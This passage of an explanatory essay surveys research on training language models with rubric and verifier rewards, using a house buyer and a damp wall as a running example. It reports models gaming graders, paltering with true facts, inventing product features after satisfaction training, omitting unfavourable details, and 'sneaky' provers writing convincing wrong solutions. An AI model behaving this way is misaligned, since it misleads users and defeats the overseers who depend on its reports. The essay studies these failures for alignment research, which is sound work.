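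The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and had a stronger model grade their answers to new questions. When training used all the criteria, the stronger model's score for the 8-billion-parameter model in medicine peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score climbed to 72%. Ignoring half of the criteria (dropout) raised the stronger model's average score over the last third of training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

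In medicine, dropout barely changed the best score reached during training, so it mainly slowed the decline. Stopping earlier might have done almost as well. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a way to choose when to stop without a panel of expensive judges. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. In all four of their runs, this likelihood stopped improving within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. Early stopping won't fix everything, though, since in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness had already dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 after 50 steps.

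The stronger judge in the dropout experiments still used a rubric, so the results can show undeserved credit but not whether the rubric left out something important. In science, the larger model met 55.9% of the criteria about comparisons with dropout and 41.9% without it. For criteria about limitations, the figures were 64.8% and 52.4%. Criteria that asked for examples improved by only about four points, so ordinary rubric training seems to have hurt analysis most, at least in this one run. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no such gain when the program ignored half of the criteria.

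*RubricArmor* (2026) objects that methods like this don't fix the rubric's faults. If a rubric never mentions the damp, having a program ignore half of its criteria won't make it reward advice about the damp.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use a program to check criteria wherever they can. Their method, developed at Huawei, works on questions about images. For a criterion with a definite answer, such as a number or a time, a language model extracts the value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model isn't shown the correct value, so it can't copy it. A separate language-model check covers the remaining criteria. An answer that fails any criterion the rubric marks as essential gets no reward, so extra details can't make up for the failure.

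Across three sets of training questions, this method beat rewarding only the final answer by 0.8 to 1.7 points, averaged over 15 benchmarks. Yu and colleagues also wrote deliberately bad responses to test the system. When a response analysed the question but never gave a final answer, the system wrongly gave credit 11.5% of the time, compared with 15.1% without the program.

These benchmarks have known answers, so they can't show whether the method makes advice more or less useful. The rule about essential criteria could prevent easily checked facts from making up for a missing judgment, because a house report that ignored the damp would score zero however many sale prices it listed. But someone would have to mark the damp as essential, and the verifier would need a reference answer to compare the judgment with.

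### Adding what the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria that penalise specific faults, but a result from Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, suggests that this may not be enough. They trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics for everyday chat questions and tracked each kind of criterion separately. As the total score rose, the score on the rubric's conciseness criteria steadily fell. Kinds of criteria with little total weight tended to lose out to kinds with a lot.

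Their remedy compares the model's answers on each kind of criterion separately and gives each kind equal weight. It raised the average score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding chat requests, from 67.4 to 72.5, and at the end of training the model's answers were 13% shorter than with the ordinary rubric reward. Rubric Dropout reached 69.5 in the same test, which gives that method some independent support. Averaging the scores for each kind of criterion without first comparing the answers did worse than the ordinary reward.

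Xia and colleagues also had a reward model score the whole answer. Their results on Arena-Hard were:

| Reward | Average score late in training |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 61.8 |
| Rubric | 67.4 |
| Whole-answer score | 77.1 |
| Rubric and whole-answer score, added together | 78.1 |
| Rubric and whole-answer score, with the overlap removed | 79.6 |

Training on the rubric alone made chat answers better than the untrained model's, unlike in the Scale AI study of medicine. Training on the whole-answer score helped much more, and adding the rubric to it improved answers only a little further. Arena-Hard also judges answers as wholes, which probably favours whole-answer scores. Still, a developer worried about what a rubric leaves out can fairly easily add a whole-answer score, at least for subjects in which people can recognise a good answer.

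In technical subjects, that may require experts. At the investment company Vanguard, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions into better search queries (*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*). Their basic reward was easy to compute, since a program checked how high the search ranked passages containing the right answer. They made small deductions for badly formed queries and for queries that lost words or names from the question. Experts then graded about 100 rewritten queries and explained their grades. From these explanations, the team built a rubric with four criteria, such as whether the query kept the meaning of the question, and blended its score into the reward.

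With the computed reward alone, the search found the answer in its top three results 71.9% of the time, the same as with no rewriting. With the expert rubric, it did so up to 74.0% of the time. To check that the model hadn't just learned to score well on the rubric, the researchers had another model answer the questions from the search results. Two outside judges, which never saw the rubric, then scored the answers. The average score rose from 0.743 to 0.755.

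These gains are small but consistent, appearing with all three weights the researchers tried for the rubric. They suggest that about 100 expert judgments can improve on a reward based only on what a program can check. But the questions had known factual answers, which the judges could see, so the test didn't involve judgments like the one about the damp. Bansal and colleagues also didn't try a rubric written without experts, so any sensible rubric may have produced the gain.

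## Answers that can be checked and still mislead

A buyer can check every claim in an answer, find nothing wrong and still come away believing something false. Suppose the house buyer asks the adviser whether the damp patch is a reason to worry, and gets one of these replies:

- "The seller treated the damp last year." The adviser quotes the seller's brochure, which does say this. In fact, the seller painted over the patch.
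- "The repair will cost about £720, because the wall is 12 square metres and treatment costs £60 per square metre." The area, the price and the multiplication are all correct. But £60 is the price of treating condensation, and this damp comes from a leaking pipe.
- "Two houses on the same street sold for £30,000 more last year." As before, the adviser leaves out the new roofs and damp treatment.

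Someone could confirm the quotation, the arithmetic and the sales in an evening, but probably couldn't find out in that time whether the seller was honest, what is causing the damp, or what the other owners did before selling.

### Genuine quotations

GopherCite, the DeepMind model that quotes web pages, shows how the brochure reply can come about. It dates from 2022 and today's models are far more capable, but its training rewarded checkable answers directly. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, started from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and trained it in a loop:

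1. They showed Gopher a few examples and had it answer questions using pages from Google Search. Each answer had a short claim, a page title and a quotation. Software could restrict the quotation to text that appeared on the page, so the model couldn't invent one.
2. Paid raters marked whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question, and supported, meaning that the quotation was enough to convince them the whole answer was true. The researchers trained Gopher to imitate answers that passed both tests.
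3. Raters also chose the better of two answers, and the researchers trained a reward model on 33,242 of these pairs.
4. Reinforcement learning pushed the model towards answers that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the version it started from.
5. Raters judged the new model's answers and the loop began again. The researchers went round it four times with short-answer questions and twice more with questions that needed an explanation.

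GopherCite answered each question by writing up to 64 candidates and returning the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters found its answers both plausible and supported on 80% of 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google, compared with 83.5% for reference answers with evidence from Wikipedia. On 121 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, GopherCite's rate was 67%.

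Much of this came from choosing among candidates. With one attempt per question, the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 61% on the factual questions and 46% on the others, while the version that had only imitated good answers scored 50% and 36%. The 80% result came from the imitating version with 64 candidates, so in that case the reward model was used only to select answers, not to train the model.

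GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when its best candidate answer scored below a threshold. When it declined the 30% of questions with the lowest-scoring answers, over 90% of its factual answers and over 80% of its explanations were plausible and supported. Since the developer sets the threshold after training, the model can't learn to decline nearly everything, as the KnowRL model did.

The reward model scored support, though, and a supported answer can be false. Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to draw out fictions and misconceptions. Raters who saw the quotations judged 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported. Other raters, who saw the same answers without the quotations but with lists of correct and incorrect answers, judged only 22.4% truthful. The original Gopher scored 31.0% on truthfulness, although it gave uninformative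 answers more often. GopherCite and Gopher had about the same share of answers that were both truthful and informative, at 22.2% and 21.2%.

The best-known failure is GopherCite's answer to "what does drinking red bull give you?" It replied "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. Raters marked the answer plausible, supported and not true. Asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it said that they burn them and quoted a passage about the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Neither source was deceptive, but the model treated a slogan and a plot summary as statements about the world. The raters' comments suggest they noticed this but still thought "supported" was the right mark.

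Menick and colleagues think the deeper problem is the format, which requires a quotation. No page says that Red Bull can't make people grow wings, so a correct answer had nothing to quote. Asked what percentage of the brain people use, GopherCite found an article debunking the 10% myth and answered correctly. Requiring a quotation therefore favours written falsehoods over truths that nobody wrote down. The house buyer has this problem because the brochure says the seller treated the wall and no document says otherwise.

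GopherCite didn't try to filter out unreliable sources. A list of approved sources would only partly help, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list covers every question. The reward model, like the raters, had only the quoted passage, so a contradiction further down the page couldn't lower the score. Menick and colleagues suggest adding a second model that searches for evidence against the answer. In the house example, that model might find nothing about the wall, but it could identify who wrote the brochure.

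### Sound-looking reasons for a wrong answer

An explanation ought to help a reader judge an answer. In the £720 reply it does the opposite, because a buyer who might have doubted a bare figure sees a calculation that works out. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, define error verifiability as how well a justification enables a reader to tell whether the answer is correct. They collect two verdicts on each answer, one from a reader who sees only the answer and one from a reader who also sees the justification. They then sort the answers into four groups and work out how often the reader with the justification was right in each:

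- v₁: wrong answers that the reader without the justification accepted
- v₂: wrong answers that this reader rejected
- v₃: correct answers that this reader rejected
- v₄: correct answers that this reader accepted

Error verifiability = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄) ÷ 4

Weighting the four scores equally keeps a reader who accepts every answer from scoring well. If a model is right 90% of the time, that reader's verdicts are also right 90% of the time. On this measure, the same reader scores 0, 0, 1 and 1, which averages 0.5, no better than guessing.

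Most of the readers in the study were AI models. To see whether these were a fair substitute for people, the researchers had 19 undergraduates judge answers to 40 competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. Justifications didn't help much, but about 150 judgments in each condition are too few to conclude that they hurt. The AI readers agreed with the students moderately well.

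The researchers then followed two small open models, Tulu 3.1 and OLMo 2, from the raw model to the finished assistant. On grade-school maths, Tulu's accuracy rose by as much as 56 percentage points, while its error verifiability changed little. Error verifiability peaked after the stage in which the model imitates good answers, then fell after training on preferences between pairs of answers. The drop was mostly in the wrong answers. Of the wrong answers that fooled a reader without the justification, the share caught by a reader with it fell from 71.7% to 60.2%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that preference training makes every justification more fluent, including the bad ones, which removes signs that something is wrong.

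Larger models did no better. In a comparison of seven finished systems on five sets of questions, the most accurate tended to have among the lowest error verifiability, and the difference was again in the wrong answers. This may be partly because a strong model gets the easy questions right, so its errors come from harder questions, where anyone would struggle to spot them. The measure adjusts for difficulty only roughly, using the verdict of a reader who hasn't seen the justification. A controlled comparison would need identical justifications from different models.

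Rewriting the justifications in a simpler, more formal or more structured style didn't reliably help, and neither did wording them to match the model's confidence. The models were often confident when they were wrong, so hedging every answer worked at least as well as hedging only the ones they were unsure of. Two methods helped, and both added information that the original justification lacked. For maths, a model compared the answer with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to show where they disagreed, which raised the measure by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and the rewritten justification flagged the doubtful ones, which raised it by 0.03 to 0.09.

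In the house example, the equivalent of the maths method would be asking the adviser for the repair cost several times. If the adviser assumed condensation in one answer and a leaking pipe in another, the buyer would learn that the £720 depends on a guess about the cause. The buyer would not learn this if the adviser made the same guess every time.

These results come from ordinary training, which doesn't aim to help readers catch errors. They show that a developer can't count on raising error verifiability just by making a model more accurate or by training it on the preferences of people or other raters. They leave open whether a reward for checkability would raise it.

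### True facts and false impressions

The reply about the two sales is paltering, or misleading with the truth. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI adviser that says an investment fund has historically had strong returns but doesn't mention its high risks.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how far accurate claims can mislead people. It reports four online experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text with an AI model that the researchers had told to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. The researchers then told participants if the model had deceived them, and a second conversation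 corrected its false claims.

Three of the experiments used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o: one with its safeguards removed, the standard one, and the standard one instructed to use only accurate and truthful arguments. An AI model with web access rated the accuracy of the claims from 0 to 100.

| Version of GPT-4o | Accuracy of claims for the theory | Share of these that were false | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against |
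|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 65.0 | 26.5% | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard | 67.5 | 22.8% | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard, accurate claims only | 85.6 | 5.9% | +4.55 | −10.98 |

The instruction removed most of the effect of arguing for a theory but made little difference to the effect of arguing against one. This is encouraging for rewarding accurate claims, since accuracy put the false side at a disadvantage in this experiment. But belief still rose by 4.55 points, even though the same fact-checking method had rated 91% of the theories false.

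The average also combines two kinds of conversation. In 14.8% of them, the model didn't argue for the theory, often because it ended up arguing against it after bringing in accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the others, the model argued for the theory with mostly accurate claims and kept 64% of the standard version's effect, which would be about 7.6 points. By rough arithmetic, about half of the improvement came from conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory, and half from weaker arguments in the rest.

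Costello and colleagues conclude that the model appears to palter, though they didn't measure paltering directly. Some of its claims were still false, which could explain part of the remaining effect. False claims probably don't explain all of it, because belief also rose by about five points in the quarter of these conversations with the most accurate claims. Claim precision measures only what the researchers call the "local" truth of each claim, not the "global" truth of the conclusion that the claims support.

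Corrections may also work less well against paltering. After the standard model had argued for a theory, the second conversation lowered belief in it to about three points below where it started. That conversation worked by rebutting false claims, and there is little to rebut in an answer made of true ones.

Throughout, the researchers told the model to persuade people and did not train it. A developer who rewards checkable claims gives no such instruction, so the experiment shows what a model can still do when each claim is checked, not what it would learn to do from those rewards. The fourth experiment suggests that a model can also be careful about which conclusion it argues for. The researchers told four newer models that they could invent evidence. When told to argue for the theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did, but GPT-5.2 usually argued against them or refused,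 and belief fell by 14.0 points.

Liang and colleagues tested small Llama models trained on user satisfaction, mainly in simulated shopping conversations. They found that the training increased plainly false claims and made paltering (misleading people with true statements) more frequent and more harmful. When a product lacked the feature a shopper wanted, one model claimed the product had it 11.8% of the time before training and 67.9% afterwards. Checking each claim would catch most of those falsehoods, but not the paltering. The paltering result is less certain than the one about false claims, because an AI judge did the labelling and people given the same task barely agreed with one another. The training also rewarded satisfaction rather than checkability.

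### Why leaving things out shouldn't pay

Economists have a well-known argument that omissions won't fool a careful reader. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100 each. The seller knows how many apples are in a box, and the law forbids lying about it. If the label says "at least six apples", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, the buyer can conclude that the box is empty. Since buyers infer the worst from whatever the seller leaves out, the seller does best to state the exact number.

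The same reasoning applies to the damp. Suppose the repair costs £2,000, £8,000, £14,000 or £20,000 with equal probability, and every seller has a builder's quote. If buyers assumed that a silent seller's repair would cost the average, £11,000, sellers with quotes of £2,000 and £8,000 would do better to show them. Buyers would then expect a silent seller's repair to cost £17,000 on average, so sellers with quotes of £14,000 would show theirs too, and buyers would take silence to mean £20,000. Economists call this unravelling.

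Milgrom (1981) proved a general version in *Good News and Bad News*. In his model, a salesman can report or conceal each of several pieces of information about a product but can't misreport any. The buyer adopts "extreme skepticism", assuming that whatever the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to reveal everything relevant.

If this carried over to AI, paltering would be self-defeating. The buyer would notice that the adviser mentioned two sales without saying what condition the houses were in, assume the worst, and ignore the comparison. A model rewarded by such a buyer would learn to mention the new roofs.

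### What a check on the claims leaves out

The theory depends on someone penalising omissions, but a verifier that checks only the claims present doesn't penalise them. Claim precision ignores missing claims, so leaving out the new roofs doesn't lower the adviser's score. The equivalent in Grossman's example would be a shopper who checks that each label is accurate but pays the same for a box without one.

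A sceptical verifier still needs to know what the adviser knows. Milgrom points out that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests dropping that assumption but doesn't work out the result. Suppose half the sellers in the damp example have never asked a builder. Two-thirds of the silent sellers then have no quote to hide, and buyers who reason correctly will assume £13,000 when a seller is silent. Sellers with quotes of £14,000 and £20,000 can now safely keep quiet. Similarly, an AI adviser that says nothing about the cause of the damp may be withholding something or may have found nothing.

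Length limits weaken the argument too. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of facts, and shows that the salesman may then report just the most favourable ones. The buyer isn't fooled, because they assume that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one, but they don't learn much. After hearing ten good facts about the house, they know only that the remaining facts are no better than the tenth, so the house could have a squeaky door or a ruinous leak.

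Grossman's result also requires statements that the buyer can easily verify. A doctor can prove which medical school they attended. But a patient might need four years of medical training to understand the doctor's contribution to the study of ulcers, and "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world" is too vague to check. So a patient can't infer anything bad from a doctor's silence about their research. Likewise, an honest adviser can't prove the damp sentence to the verifier, so leaving it out is no sign of dishonesty.

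Finally, silence has to mean bad news. Grossman's seller always wants to seem to have more apples, and buyers know that. According to *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a seller who is unsure what the audience wants may stay silent. An AI adviser may have no stake in the sale. If training taught it to drop sentences about damp because they earn no reward, it will drop them whether the repair costs £200 or £20,000, and the buyer will learn nothing from the omission, however sceptical they are.

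Markets may not correct for a lack of scepticism. According to *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which applies disclosure theory to AI, developers whose products are easy to replace can win users with flattery and signs of trustworthiness instead of output that is easy to verify.

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how prompted models respond when more of what they say can be checked. In its game, a sender model knows the details of, say, a used car and writes a message about them. A receiver model then estimates the details, and the sender gains if some of the estimates are too high. One pair of models, Grok 4.1 Fast as sender and GPT-5 mini as receiver, played under three sets of rules. When the receiver could check nothing, the sender invented and exaggerated a great deal. It did so less when the receiver could check some details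 at a cost. When the receiver learned the true value of everything the sender mentioned, the sender mostly stopped inventing things and left out unfavourable details instead.

When claims could be checked, the sender misled by leaving things out instead of making false claims, as the theory would predict for a reader who isn't sceptical enough. But in this game the receiver's estimates were still most accurate under those rules, and least accurate when it could check nothing and the sender could lie freely.

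In the tournament between all five models that Mahmud and colleagues tested, the receivers weren't very suspicious of omissions. In the larger version of the game, senders left out at least half of the details, weighted by importance. As receivers, at least three of the five models assumed roughly the same values for the missing details as they would have without any message. Each claim reduced the sender's payoff, so an omission didn't always signal bad news, but Grossman's buyer would probably have guessed lower.

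A developer can restore some of the penalty for silence. A rubric could require the adviser to estimate the repair cost or say that it couldn't find one. Unlike a buyer dealing with a seller, the developer can also see which pages the model read, so a verifier could check whether the adviser read about the new roofs and left them out. That check wouldn't help with a judgment that no page contains.

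Grossman proposes warranties for qualities that are too costly to verify. A buyer can't easily inspect how well a manufacturer built a car, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, and a seller of bad cars can't afford to promise free repairs. Training could do something similar by recording the adviser's estimate for the damp and scoring it once a builder had finished the work. This would be slow and expensive, and it would cover only the questions that somebody follows up, but it would give the adviser a reason to include the estimate.

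## What checkability training costs in accuracy

Researchers have mainly used maths problems to measure how much accuracy models lose when trained to be checkable, because the correct answers are known. Kirchner and colleagues found that a model trained to be both checkable and correct got fewer answers right than one trained only to be correct, and called the lost accuracy a "legibility tax". They took the idea from the AI safety researcher Jan Leike, whose *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022) uses "performance tax" for any ability a model loses through efforts to align it.

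The same reward can cause both a legibility tax and a streetlight effect, but they are different problems. Suppose the house buyer asks what the repair will cost. One adviser could work out the right figure from how the wall was built, but instead multiplies the area by a standard price because the buyer can follow that method, and gets the wrong figure. This is a legibility tax. Another adviser says nothing about the repair and lists four sale prices, which is the streetlight effect. A developer with an answer key can measure the legibility tax by counting wrong answers, but this count misses the streetlight effect because the second adviser gave no wrong answers.

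### How a prover-verifier game works

Kirchner and colleagues first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school maths problems. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer. It also began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, its working was largely unintelligible, even when the final answer was right.

To prevent this, the researchers set up the game between a large prover and a small verifier. The prover was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. In each round, the verifier trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, then the prover trained on different problems. The researchers added the prover's new solutions to the verifier's training data and reset both models to their starting versions before the next round.

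A trick that fooled the verifier in one round was therefore less likely to work in the next, so the prover had to find subtler ones. In OpenAI's example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In the first round, the sneaky prover claimed that 5 × 9 = 36. By the third, it multiplied correctly but used the wrong number, making Shawna 3 × 5 = 15 and her father 75.

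The reward depended on how convincing a solution was compared with the prover's other attempts at the same problem. In the helpful role, a solution earned:

- **Correct, with an above-average verifier score:** the amount by which it beat the average
- **Wrong, with an above-average score:** minus that amount
- **Average or below:** −1, whether right or wrong

The last rule may explain part of the accuracy loss. A correct solution that the small verifier finds hard to follow is penalized as much as an unconvincing wrong one, so the reward discourages the prover from using such methods even if they are the ones that work. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, but training went worse. They suspect that the prover's two roles quickly developed different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning to find errors.

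### What people could judge in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then had 75 people judge the solutions under the 45-second limit. They only plot the results, but other sources give approximate figures. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, by Kim and Lee, puts the model's accuracy at 80% after training for correctness alone and 60% after the game. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

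| Version of the model | Accuracy on grade-school maths | How well people judged its solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | About 40% (implied) | Reliably |
| Trained only for correctness | About 80% | Nearly twice as many errors |
| After the game | About 60% | About as well as at the start |

The game kept solutions as easy to judge as they were at the start, at the expense of about 20 points of accuracy. The human evidence is fairly solid, with 15,983 judgments and an equal number of right and wrong solutions shown to each person. But the researchers could only use problems that a model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which excluded about a third of the set. The figures also come from older models on problems that are easy for today's systems, so they are weak evidence of how large the loss would be now.

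Kirchner and colleagues think they may have overstated the accuracy lost to checkability training. They could have stopped the correctness-only training earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, though they knew of no principled way to choose when. They also trained the prover's working to serve as its explanation, and a model may reason less well when it has to reason in a form the verifier can follow.

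The game also produces a model that is good at writing convincing wrong solutions. In a pilot study, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions in later rounds. This evidence is weak because only ten people took part, and they judged the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness could have affected their judgments.

### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in any way and training another to turn the first model's working into a clear justification. Kim and Lee did this in 2026 with Llama-2-7b-chat, a small open model. They trained one copy, the solver, to get maths problems right and then froze it. They trained a second copy, the translator, to rewrite the solver's working for a smaller verifier.

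A translation is faithful if its final answer matches the solver's, whether or not that answer is right. The translator also has a sneaky role, in which it argues convincingly for a wrong answer. The researchers give it the correct answer so that it can avoid it. Kim and Lee prove that at equilibrium, when the verifier moves first and neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the translator is always faithful and the verifier accepts all of its correct answers and no wrong ones. Real training only approximates this equilibrium.

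They tested the models on 1,024 problems:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |
| Solver, trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |

The ordinary game was 34.7 points less accurate than the solver, while the translator was only 0.1 points less accurate. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time.

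But faithfulness nearly guarantees this result, since a translator that copied the solver's working word for word would also match its accuracy. Kim and Lee didn't test whether people found the translations easier to check. They report that the translations became shorter and more structured, and that the sneaky translator needed more training to fool the verifier in the second round than in the first. In a preliminary run with an even smaller verifier, they saw little improvement in legibility.

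The size of the accuracy loss they removed is also uncertain, because their ordinary prover had to write its proof without working through the problem first. They accept that this could have been another main cause of its low score.

The translator also has to explain the solver's mistakes. The solver was wrong on 43% of the test problems, and translating a wrong solution faithfully means arguing for a wrong answer. In the theory, the translator earns more for making that argument convincing, and the verifier is supposed to reject it anyway. In the actual training, an argument for a wrong answer lost reward, but it lost less if it was convincing. An argument more convincing than average lost only its margin above the average, which can't reach 2 with four attempts per problem, while any other lost 2. A buyer with an adviser like this might get a very clear explanation of a wrong repair cost.

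### Handing over mid-solution

West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Tandem Training for Language Models*, count a solution as intelligible to a weaker model if that model can take over at random points without ruining it. They train for this without a verifier. Before each word, a coin toss decides whether the model being trained (the senior) or a frozen weaker one (the junior) writes it. The reward depends only on whether the final answer is right, so the senior does best when it writes text the junior can continue.

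The paper illustrates the aim with a proof that the whole numbers from 1 to n add up to n(n + 1)/2. A strong model might begin by defining a generating function, which many readers couldn't follow. Starting with the case n = 1 and working upwards proves the same thing in a way more people can check.

In the main experiment, the senior was a version of Llama 2 trained on grade-school maths, and the junior was the ordinary chat version. The senior wrote its calculations in a special notation that the junior didn't use. The notation appeared in 99% of the senior's answers before training and in none after 20 updates. When the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, the senior switched to that language.

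The senior's accuracy fell from 39% to 33% by the time the notation disappeared and later settled at around 30%, compared with the junior's 24%. The handoffs probably weren't the main cause, because when West and colleagues trained the senior the same way without a junior, accuracy still fell from 40% to 34%, and the notation stayed. They attribute the drop to the training method, which learns only from successful attempts, mostly at easier problems. A version that also learned from failures and gave less weight to the junior's words kept its accuracy at about 40% and still dropped the notation.

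This is the best evidence that a model can adapt to a weaker partner with almost no loss of accuracy. But losing one notation is a small change, and nobody asked people whether the new solutions were easier to check. The experiment also casts some doubt on Kim and Lee's comparison. The junior is the same model Kim and Lee trained. With only two worked examples in its instructions, it scored 24%, slightly more than their ordinary prover scored after training, though on a slightly different test.

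### Whether the separation helps outside maths

A faithfulness condition could help with the damp. Suppose the solver concludes that the repair will cost more than the discount. If the translator loses reward whenever its version drops or reverses that conclusion, it can't leave the conclusion out just because the verifier can't confirm it. Checking whether two texts reach the same conclusion is also much easier than finding out what is behind the plaster. This only works if something else has rewarded the solver for good judgments.

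The translator can then restate the judgment and give the reasons for it: the discount is £15,000, the patch is below a bathroom, and leaks tend to cost more to repair than condensation. The buyer can confirm the discount and the bathroom's location. But the conclusion also depends on whether the pipe is leaking, which the buyer can't learn from any rewording. In maths, by contrast, the question contains everything needed to check the answer, so a clearer solution can make the whole answer checkable.

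The verifier would also be hard to train, because there is no answer key for the damp. A developer could still reward the translator for convincing the verifier, but the verifier couldn't learn which convincing arguments about damp were wrong. The translator would then probably get better at making its claims look supported.

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) provides some evidence on where clearer working helps. The researchers gave much weaker models parts of the working from 12 finished models and measured how often the weaker models then reached the right answer. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th on this measure, although Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the next most accurate, came first. Weak models were also better at judging whether maths solutions were correct when the working came from models that scored well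 on this measure. This was only partly true for logic puzzles. For graduate-level science questions, the relationship disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because checking the answers required facts that the weak models didn't know and couldn't derive from the working.

These are correlations between finished systems, and no one trained a model to score well on the measure. A buyer could also look up a scientific fact that a small model lacks, but couldn't look up the damp.

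*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues more generally that when people take advice from AI, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification however the AI explains itself. Translation can remove obstacles to checking that come from the solver's writing, such as odd notation or five overlapping methods, but not those that come from the question.

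*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers guarantees for statements that are definitely true or false, and it counts a check as evidence only if the check has a known chance of exposing an error. For example, if a conference schedule must meet 20 requirements and the organiser checks one at random, the check has at least a 1 in 20 chance of catching a faulty schedule, whatever the AI says in its defence. The claim that the repair will cost more than the discount is also true or false, but asking the adviser for its reasons has no known chance of exposing a mistake. Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as evidence either.

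### Why maths problems can't reveal omissions

A model can't gain by leaving out the answer to a maths problem, because a solution without a final answer is marked wrong. The answer is also all that's required, so a correct, readable solution has no further judgment to leave out. But advice about a house can look complete even if it doesn't mention that the house is damp.

The measurements couldn't detect an omission either. All of these experiments recorded how often the final answer was right, and some also recorded how well a person or a weaker model could judge it. If the same training made a house adviser stop mentioning damp, neither measure would change. So neither a large legibility tax nor its removal shows whether there is a streetlight effect.

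One example suggests that the game changes what a model writes. Before training, OpenAI's model solved the problem about Shawna's father in two sentences. After five rounds, it used nine, including one that repeated Aliya's age from the question. Small steps like these are easy to check and do no harm in a maths solution, but they would nearly fill an answer limited to ten sentences. OpenAI chose this example, though, and Kim and Lee's translations became shorter.

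Kirchner and colleagues want to extend their method to less clear-cut tasks, but the method needs a fixed set of possible final answers, each marked right or wrong. To look for omissions, a developer would need questions where the best answer includes a judgment that the verifier can't confirm but someone else, such as the builder, can eventually confirm. The developer could play the game on these questions and count how often the model mentioned the repair before and after the game.

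## Easily measured problems in AI-run safety research

AI companies have begun to use AI agents for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. Much of this research helps companies decide whether the next model is safe to release. If a company gets that decision wrong, it may find out only after the model has done serious harm.

An agent rewarded for checkable results might concentrate on problems that have a benchmark and neglect the rest. The streetlight effect would then influence which problems it works on as well as what it puts in each answer. Christiano similarly argued that progress on measurable goals would outpace progress on others.

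### Human researchers

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), the alignment researcher John Wentworth retells the joke about the drunk and argues that most human safety researchers already behave like him. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months trying to find out what a model really knows when nobody can rely on its answers. She realises she is getting nowhere and moves to governance work. Bob works on debate, in which two AIs argue and a person judges. He gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he has made progress on something, but they would find it very hard to measure whether his work will help humanity survive. If this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

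The story explains how a field could drift, but Wentworth takes it as given that this one has and leaves the case for that to other posts. He also accepts that the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. A later reviewer of the post argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is correct prioritisation, because people should consider whether they can make progress on a problem.

Alice, unlike the man in Copley Square, saw no alternative, but Wentworth thinks other people would. In his experience, people with roughly the technical background of a physics postdoc tend to see a way in immediately. If he is right, the field has an alternative to searching under the streetlight, though people who see a way in may still get no further than Alice did.

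### Safety verdicts that people judge badly

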